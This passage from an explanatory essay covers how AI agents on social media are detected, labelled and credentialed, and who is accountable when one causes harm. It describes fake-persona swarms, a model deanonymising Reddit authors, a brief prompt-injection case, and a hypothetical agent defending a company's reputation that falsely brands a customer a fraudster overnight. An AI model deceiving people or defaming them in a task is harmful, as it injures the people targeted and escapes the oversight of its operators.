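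Busy accounts can look alike by chance. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, correct for this. They list the reposts, hashtags and links that each account shared, give rare items more weight, and calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts. They then estimate how similar two equally busy accounts would be if they had picked items at random in proportion to each item's popularity. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce this less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

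Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of the method on nine known influence operations. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, with scores ranging from nearly perfect for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the campaign's. The method also needs plenty of activity. Only 124 of the 699 accounts in a Chinese operation had shared enough for the researchers to assess them.

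A platform had already caught each of the nine operations. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) used a language model to write campaigns and inserted them into a dataset of 1.07 million real Telegram messages, so they knew which messages belonged to a campaign. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed when a campaign lacked those features. A detector that compared meanings, even across languages, found loud campaigns but not quiet ones, and it raised more false alarms for some political perspectives than for others.

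Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors in simulated networks of agents. But when Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated Telegram, every detector failed because messages in the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than those in real ones.

A network of similar accounts may be innocent. On TikTok, users copy each other's sounds and formats because the app encourages it, and *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) found that such trends appeared as the larger networks. Investigators still have to find out whether the accounts mislead people about who runs them.

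### Operators

Investigators mostly identify operators from records that outsiders can't see. A platform records the internet address and device used for each login, the phone number or email address linked to the account, and who paid for its advertising. If forty accounts that claim to belong to different people log in from one phone, they probably have one operator. In 2017 Facebook disclosed that the Internet Research Agency had paid for some political advertisements in roubles. No single trace is conclusive, because a whole university may share an internet address and anyone can hold roubles. Investigators therefore look for several traces that point to the same operator.

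Models can now sometimes tell from a text which developer's model wrote it. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for nearly every text by an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model, but for only 35% of texts by models from eight other developers. It attributed most texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. Even a correct answer identifies only the model's developer, which may have thousands of customers or give the model away.

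Models are better at identifying people who write their own posts. Given a single recent Reddit comment and no web search, Fable 5.2 named the account that wrote it 31% of the time, and 69% of the time for users with more than 500 posts in the past year. This works because the model saw other writing by the same people in training, and deleting old posts doesn't remove them from existing models. It works poorly on machine-written text, so anonymous people are at more risk than the operators of agents.

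### Labels, identifiers and delegation

Agents could also declare what they are, most simply through a label that the operator or the platform adds to the account. The label shows that software runs the account and sometimes who manages it. An honest operator loses little by using one, but the operator of 300 fake residents would ruin the deception by labeling them, and so has no reason to comply unless the platform can detect the accounts anyway.

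In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a more informative version. Each running copy of a system would have its own identifier, much as each car has a number plate. The company that deploys the system would normally issue the identifier, and others could use it to look up details of the system, who is responsible for it and any past incidents. A business could refuse to deal with an agent that has no identifier, which would give operators a reason to obtain one.

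That incentive is weaker on social media, where an agent without an identifier can pass as a person because people's accounts don't have one either. A shop, by contrast, can demand an identifier with any order it receives through its interface for agents.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a way for an agent to prove that it acts for someone. The scheme extends the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One credential, from an identity provider, confirms who the user is. A second identifies the agent, and the user authorises a third that links the two and limits what the agent may do. The museum could authorise its agent to post and reply until the exhibition closes, but not to read private messages. The platform would see who had authorised the agent and could reject any action outside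 those limits.

Honest operators have good reason to use a delegation scheme, because it gives their agents access without handing over a password. Someone running fake personas would avoid it, or find another person or a shell company to authorise the agents. Delegation also proves only who gave permission, so an authorised agent can still deceive people.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

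Since dishonest operators won't label their agents, another approach is to let people prove that they are people. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe one way to do this in *Personhood credentials* (2024). A government or another trusted institution checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, then issues one, which the person might keep on a phone. When a website requests proof, the phone sends a cryptographic proof that its owner holds a valid credential. The website receives a pseudonym that stays the same for that person on that site but differs on every other site, so it can limit each person to one account or a few. It doesn't receive the person's name or any information about which credential they hold. Even if the issuer and the website pooled their records, they should not be able to connect the account to the name.

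A dishonest operator might rent these credentials from people. If each credential allowed one account, the operator would need 10,000 people to run 10,000 accounts, the number that IntelEye said it bought. The operator would need fewer people if there were several issuers, because each person could get a credential from each issuer. A credential also doesn't show who writes the posts, since its owner can let an agent use the account.

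Privacy is the most serious objection. Although the website learns almost nothing, the issuer may need to see a passport or scan a face, and such records can leak. In October 2025 Discord said that hackers who had attacked a contractor might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, collected for purposes such as checking ages. A personhood scheme could avoid leaving copies with every website, but the issuer would still be a target for hackers.

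Credentials also give their issuers power. A government could refuse them to its critics, and people without identity documents might be unable to get them. Adler and colleagues recognise these risks. Having several issuers would reduce them, but would also allow each person more accounts. A dissident may also reasonably doubt that the cryptography works. If platforms made credentials compulsory, that dissident might stay silent, while a well-funded campaign could rent the credentials it needed. Optional credentials would do less harm, but readers might come to distrust anyone without one.

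Delegation threatens anonymity more than personhood credentials do if the platform learns the user's legal name. When someone uses an agent to translate complaints about an employer, the platform only needs to know that the agent is authorised, so a pseudonym would be enough.

### What platforms require

Apart from any legal duty to disclose, platforms have their own rules. Most allow some automation and forbid deceptive uses of it.

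| Platform | Rules on automation | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| X | Bans automated likes; allows automated replies only to people who have asked for or invited contact | Optional "Automated" label that names the managing account |
| Facebook and Instagram | Ban fake accounts; automated access needs Meta's permission | Labels on some AI-generated content |
| TikTok | Bans deceptive automation and networks of accounts run in bulk | Creators must label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video |
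| Reddit | Allows useful bots; individual forums can ban them | Label for permitted automated accounts, announced in March 2026 |
| Bluesky | Bots may interact only with users who tag them | Bots can label their own profiles |

X's and Bluesky's rules would both allow the museum's agent to answer the person who asked it about the lift, but not to invite the cycling club, which had never contacted the museum. Both rules depend on who started the conversation, which a platform can check without knowing whether a model wrote the reply.

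TikTok's labelling rule covers content rather than accounts, so an agent that posts only real photographs would not need a label, but a person who posts a realistic AI video would have to label it. Muñoz and Pericàs Riera note that Meta also labels the replies of bots that influencers can create in its AI Studio.

Reddit said in March 2026 that it would ask suspicious accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. This use of proof of personhood affects far fewer people than checking every user would.

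### The "big fat fish" on Bilibili

In the autumn of 2026, agents that openly presented themselves as AI crowded the comments on Bilibili, a large Chinese video site. Many were named "Big Fat Fish" and used pictures of a blue-haired whale girl who represents the AI company DeepSeek. According to *从猫狗大战到AI养鱼，互联网的动物开始替人打工了* (新立场, 2026), the agents found videos, read the subtitles, commented and chatted with one another. A programmer known as Yupi had to search through the agents' comments to find out what real viewers thought of a tutorial. Yupi spent half a day writing a browser extension, the "Big Fat Fish Removal Plan", that marks suspected AI accounts and lets users hide their comments.

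Schroeder and colleagues had proposed something similar, an optional "AI shield" that would let users hide posts likely to come from a swarm. They warned that swarms could corrupt it by reporting their opponents. The Bilibili agents were easier to hide because they weren't pretending to be people.

On 20 November Bilibili asked its users how it should deal with these AI agent accounts. IT之家's *B站就AI“大肥鱼”智能体账号泛滥发布调查问卷，征集治理意见* (2026) reported that Bilibili also urged operators to state in the account's name or signature that it was AI, and to limit how often it posted. The second request matters because labels prevent deception but don't reduce the number of comments users have to scroll past.

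A label also doesn't show how much the AI does. The craze began in October with an account called "Miss Claude is running this". IT之家 wrote that AI chose the account's topics, made its videos and ran it day to day. But 新立场 reported that a person registered the account and published the videos, which would make it less agentic than the fish in the comments.

Meta had caused similar confusion with 28 AI characters it introduced on Facebook and Instagram in 2023. Lucia (2026) recalls in *AI agent accounts on Bilibili and beyond* that Meta later said people had managed the profiles. Meta removed the profiles in January 2025, after users complained that they couldn't block them. Lucia suggests separate labels for characters that people manage and for agents that act more independently. Platforms would often have to rely on operators to choose the right label.

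## Who is accountable for what an agent does

A label can show that software runs an account, and an identifier may make it possible to trace the operator, but neither determines whether the operator should be held accountable for a post that nobody ordered, expected or read before it was published.

Suppose a company that sells children's bunk beds tells an agent to "defend our reputation online". At eleven one night, a customer named Ruth Keller posts that one of the company's beds collapsed. The agent searches for her name and finds a news report about a different Ruth Keller, in another city, who went to prison for insurance fraud. It replies that nobody should believe Keller because she is a convicted fraudster. By the time a manager sees the reply at nine the next morning, 40,000 people have read it.

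Suppose an employee had instead asked a chatbot for a draft, received the same accusation and posted it. The harm to Keller would be the same, but the employee would have read the accusation before posting it, could have checked the news report and could be asked why they didn't. With the agent, nobody at the company knew that Keller had complained.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Matthias (2004) argued that machines would increasingly cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts from the usual rule that someone who uses a machine as its manual describes is responsible for the results, because the manual lets them predict and so control what the machine does. If the machine doesn't work as described, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes neither has control, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because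 radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

Matthias thought that learning machines would often do things for which nobody is responsible. In his view, people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control, and nobody can foresee or control a particular act of a machine that keeps learning while it works. The machine can't take the blame either. Society therefore has to accept this gap in responsibility or give up the machines, and Matthias considered giving them up unrealistic.

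One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer can reply that the lift worked as designed, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. He adds that an autonomous agent acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not learn of a fault until much later.

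The lift changes its own program as it runs, whereas the parameters of the bunk-bed agent's model stay fixed. The agent is still hard to predict because its behaviour depends on its saved notes and on what strangers post, so Matthias's argument applies to it fairly well.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The company could easily have predicted that an agent that looks up critics and answers them would eventually post something false about one, even if it could not have predicted that the agent would confuse these two women on that night. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, argues that foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for moral responsibility. The owner of a self-driving car knows that it could hit a cyclist, though not when or where. An owner who doesn't know this should, and can't plead ignorance any more than a driver who runs a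 red light can plead ignorance of the rule.

A short calculation shows how predictable an unpredictable agent can be. Suppose it posts 100 replies a day about named people, and one in 2,000 contains a serious false accusation. Over 90 days, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^9,000 ≈ 99%

The company can be almost certain of an accident without being able to say which reply will cause it.

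Matthias anticipated this kind of reply, writing in a footnote that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help assign responsibility. This seems too strict. A haulage firm with a thousand lorries still has to check their brakes, even though it knows only roughly how many accidents to expect next year and not where they will happen.

According to the handbook chapter, a gap in accountability can remain when nobody foresaw the consequences and nobody should have. If the agent posted an accurate reply about bed slats, and another company's agent misread it and cancelled 5,000 orders for timber, the bunk-bed company could fairly say that no reasonable person would have thought of that. It can't say the same about a false accusation, especially now. Each publicised accident makes similar ones easier to foresee, and an agent's attack on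 the programmer Scott Shambaugh made the news in February 2026.

### Giving up control

To show that people can be responsible without having control, the chapter describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could do nothing at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drive knowing the risk.

The bunk-bed company also gave up control in advance, but with less excuse. Matthias's argument is strongest where supervision is impossible, such as when a machine diagnoses lung cancer in a region without a pathologist. He points out that nobody would need such a machine if an expert could supervise each one. But the company had employees who could read a reply, and it could have held every post about a named person until morning.

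Matthias also counts cases in which supervision is possible but too expensive. Cost is a poor excuse here, because accepting it would let a company reduce its responsibility by dismissing the people who check its posts.

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) question whether knowledge and control should be conditions for responsibility. They draw on cognitive science to argue that people, too, have limited knowledge of what they are doing and limited control over it. An employee who posts the chatbot's draft at the end of a long shift may not know why they didn't check it, but Keller would still hold them responsible. If responsibility required full knowledge and control, people would not be responsible for much of what they ordinarily do, even without AI.

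Part of Matthias's gap remains after these replies. An employee who made up the accusation to punish Keller would be guilty of lying. Here an agent made it up and no person lied, so the most Keller can accuse anyone of is carelessness, even though she was called a criminal in front of 40,000 people.

### Can the agent answer for itself?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard sees responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to new technological entities, and disagrees both with those who want to ban AI because of the gap and with those who want to bridge it. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes one part of such a process, in which people who suffer harm demand reasons and so help to identify who is responsible.

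Keller could put her demand to the agent. It might write a graceful apology and save a note to check identities in future, which would be useful. But it has no money to pay her and nothing to lose by admitting fault. According to the handbook chapter, nobody can be morally responsible unless other people's reactions can affect them, and AI systems don't currently meet this condition.

People hold a company responsible even though it has no feelings of its own. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, the philosopher List suggests that AI systems could bear responsibility in a similar way. But a company has assets, and people whose job is to respond to complaints and court orders. Holding an agent responsible would help Keller only if the agent had something equivalent. Until agents do, Tigard's process works for her only if a person or company responds.

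Other philosophers reject the responsibility gap because they see plenty of people to hold responsible. *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) argues that some harms are blameless and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators and others. Kiener (2025) thinks the real difficulty is that too many parties are responsible. Kiener's view fits Keller's case better than Matthias's does, but she still has to work out who owes her what.

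### Four parties

The operator chose the agent's goal, but the maker of the agent software, the developer of the model and the platform also helped put the accusation online. Jenkins and colleagues write that whoever oversees an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow. Nobody had all four at eleven that night. The company had the power and the authority, but nobody there was watching.

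| Party | What it knew | What it could have done beforehand | What it can do for Keller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company (operator) | The goal, and that nobody would read the replies overnight | Required approval for posts about named people | Delete the reply, publish a correction, pay her |
| Maker of the agent software | That users leave agents unattended | Made such approval the default setting | Very little, apart from changing the default for others |
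| Model developer | How often the model makes false claims in tests | Trained the model to check identities before accusing anyone | Provide records, if it has them; stop serving the company |
| Platform | That the account was posting, and perhaps that it was automated | Limited or labelled automated replies | Remove the reply and show readers a correction |

The company bears most of the responsibility because it stood to gain from the agent's work and could most easily have prevented the harm. Its instruction to defend a reputation was also badly chosen, because discrediting critics is one way to do that.

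The software maker's share of the blame depends on what it told its users. A firm that advertised the agent as safe to leave alone deserves much more blame than a volunteer who gave the program away with a clear warning. A model developer also deserves more blame if it knew its model often confused people with the same name and kept quiet. The platform could hardly have picked out this reply from millions, but once Keller complains, it knows about the reply and can remove it in minutes.

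A small change to the story can shift these shares of blame. If someone had used a prompt injection to tell the agent that Keller was a fraudster, that person would be most to blame, but the company would still have to explain why its agent published what a stranger told it.

Working out each party's share of responsibility requires records, and Jenkins and colleagues point out that different parties may hold them. The platform has a record of when the reply appeared, the company's control program may have logged the search, and the developer may have a copy of what the model received. These records can contain other customers' private messages, so keeping all of them for years in case of a dispute creates a privacy problem.

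### Negligence and an employer's liability

Courts can decide Keller's case without settling Matthias's argument. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and a court can find that it didn't even though nobody could have predicted the particular reply.

An employer's liability for its staff goes further. If an employee wrongs someone in the course of their work, the employer generally has to pay even if it chose, trained and supervised that employee carefully. Keller could therefore sue the company over the employee's post without proving that management did anything wrong, and she could also sue the employee.

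An agent is not an employee, so the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs doesn't automatically cover it. In a 2020 law review article that Raji and Bashir include in their review, Lior proposes applying the rule to AI by analogy. The reasons for the rule mostly apply to agents too, since the company decides what work to delegate, profits from it and can buy insurance. But the rule normally requires that the employee committed a wrong, and software can't be negligent or malicious in the legal sense.

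A court could avoid the difficulty by treating the agent as a tool and the reply as the company's own statement, just as it would a post published by a scheduling tool. This seems the better approach, although it leaves open whose knowledge counts when liability depends on what the speaker knew.

### European law

The EU's AI Act doesn't contain the word "agent", as Conventus Law notes, but the transparency duties in its Article 50 cover agents and have applied since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments that summer postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 50's only grace period gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to mark their output in a machine-readable format. Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that that grace period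 had expired.

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and release it or put it into service under their own name, from deployers, who use a system under their authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that deciding what the system is for and how to use it is enough to have this authority, even without technical control. The bunk-bed company is therefore a deployer, no matter how little it could predict or control the agent's replies. Employees who ran the agent on the company's instructions are not separate deployers. If the company had only hired an advertising agency and let the agency decide whether and how to use AI, the company would not be a deployer.

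Providers must design AI systems that interact with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, the agent must identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding, but on this reading Keller should have been able to tell that the reply came from the company's AI.

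Deployers have to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include consumer safety according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The company's reply seems to fall under this rule because it was public and told other parents whom to believe about a bed that might collapse, though the company might argue that it was only answering one customer.

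Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, so checking only the spelling isn't enough.

An agent that publishes without supervision can't meet these conditions because nobody reviews its posts, even if the company accepts full legal responsibility for them. A second model couldn't do the review, because the Commission requires "natural persons". If the company took editorial responsibility, an employee who knew the subject and checked the news report could publish the chatbot's draft without a label. Only correcting punctuation, or clicking "approve" without reading, would not be enough.

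These duties would have done little for Keller. Readers would have learned from a label that AI wrote the accusation, but not that it was false. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but they would not compensate her. The Act also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who ran the same agent as a hobby would not have to label its posts.

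She has to rely mainly on national defamation law for compensation. EU data protection law also gives her the right to have false information about her corrected. A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products released after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury and for damage to property or data, but not for a lost reputation. In 2025, the Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

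Under the Digital Services Act, a platform is not liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about it, but then it must act quickly to keep that protection. It must also provide a way to report posts, and a report counts as knowledge if a careful reviewer could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Keller's report should therefore include proof that she isn't the woman in the news story.

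Under the same law, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue tick misled users about whether accounts were authentic. Against a swarm of fake residents, these duties matter more than the AI Act's labels, because they apply to the platform even when nobody can find the operator.

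### American law

To win a defamation case in the United States, Keller would generally have to show that the company published a false statement of fact about her to other people, that it was at least negligent in doing so, and that the statement harmed her. The accusation of fraud is a statement of fact, and 40,000 people read it. The dispute would mostly be about negligence. Her lawyers could argue that the company was negligent because it let an agent accuse people overnight with nobody checking.

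A politician or celebrity would have to prove more. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures, have had to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court looked for this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication, but when an agent publishes by itself, no person considers the statement beforehand. This is the closest American law comes to Matthias's gap, and a company could benefit from it by not checking what its agent publishes.

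In 1989 the Supreme Court accepted that deliberately avoiding the truth can be evidence of actual malice. So a company that kept running its agent after several false accusations, and made sure nobody read the replies, would have a weak defence.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". It normally protects the platform, even if the platform ignores Keller's complaint, but it probably doesn't protect the company, because the company's own agent made the accusation. If the agent had only reposted another user's accusation, the company would have a much better claim to protection, although the post might have harmed Keller just as much.

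The model developer's position is less clear. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the information, and the model generated the words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision as members of Congress, have said it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. A developer could argue that its customer supplied the goal, the search results and the account.

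A 2018 California law forbids using a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot, and platforms have no duties under the law. It defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, produced by software rather than a person. An agent would usually qualify, but one whose operator approves every post might not. The bunk-bed agent could fall outside the law because defending a reputation is not clearly an attempt to sell beds.

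Another California law, in force since January 2026, addresses the responsibility gap. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which leaves the court to decide what was foreseeable.

### What courts have decided

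Several rulings come close to Keller's case. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a complaint from Jake Moffatt, who had received wrong information about discounts for bereaved passengers from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it ordered the airline to pay.

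In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Grok's account on X had posted the false claim that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court attributed the statement to xAI, which ran the account. Grok was answering users who had addressed it, so it was closer to a reply program than to an agent with its own goal. But the court's reasoning would suit Keller well.

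A Georgia judge ruled the other way in May 2025. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The judge decided for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had received a warning that ChatGPT could be wrong and had quickly established that the claim was false. Walters had also failed to prove negligence. The bunk-bed company would find it harder to use this defence, because its reply went to thousands of strangers without a warning.

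Amazon and Perplexity went to court over Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which shopped on Amazon through its users' accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that the agent probably had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court temporarily paused the order later that month. If other courts follow the judge's reasoning, an operator who gives an agent the password to a social media account may still need the platform's permission.

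### Operators who never answer

All of this assumes that Keller can find the operator. The handbook chapter distinguishes cases where the responsible person can't be found from Matthias's gap, where no one is responsible. Its example of the first is someone who steps in chewing gum and can't find the person who dropped it. An anonymous operator is likewise still responsible, but for Keller the practical result is much the same as if no one were.

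If the accusation came from an account with no company name on it, she could sue an unnamed defendant in the United States and ask the court to order the platform to hand over its records. Many courts first require evidence that her claim is sound, because the same procedure could expose whistleblowers and other legitimate critics. The records may lead only to a disposable email address and a rented connection. The model's developer might have further records if the agent used a company's hosted model, but not if the operator ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

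Even if the operator is found, holding them accountable may be difficult. A court in one country can order someone in another to pay, but collecting the money usually requires help from courts there. American courts, for example, may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless it meets American standards of free speech or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. An operator working for a hostile government can probably ignore the judgment.

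These obstacles multiply. If victims find the operator 20% of the time, sue in 25% of those cases and collect the money in 40% of those, an operator pays for

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 2%

of the harm it causes. For damages of $50,000, the expected cost is $1,000. A furniture company with an office and a bank account faces much higher odds of having to pay. Liability therefore gives honest businesses a strong reason to supervise their agents, and has far less effect on the people most likely to use agents to deceive.

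The platform can act without knowing who the operator is. In the EU, Keller's report puts pressure on it to remove the reply, but in the United States she may have to rely on the platform choosing to do so. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's Supreme Court decided that Section 230 protected the review site Yelp from a court order to take down reviews. The order came from a defamation case that a lawyer had won against the reviewer, who never appeared in court.

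Removing the reply and telling its readers that it was false would serve some of the purposes of holding a person responsible. According to the handbook chapter, preventing a repetition and affirming a victim's dignity don't always require a person to punish. But Keller may have lost work or friends in the meantime, and a correction doesn't make up for that. The agent may also still be running. If its operator has forgotten about it, only those who supply its account, model or computer can stop it.
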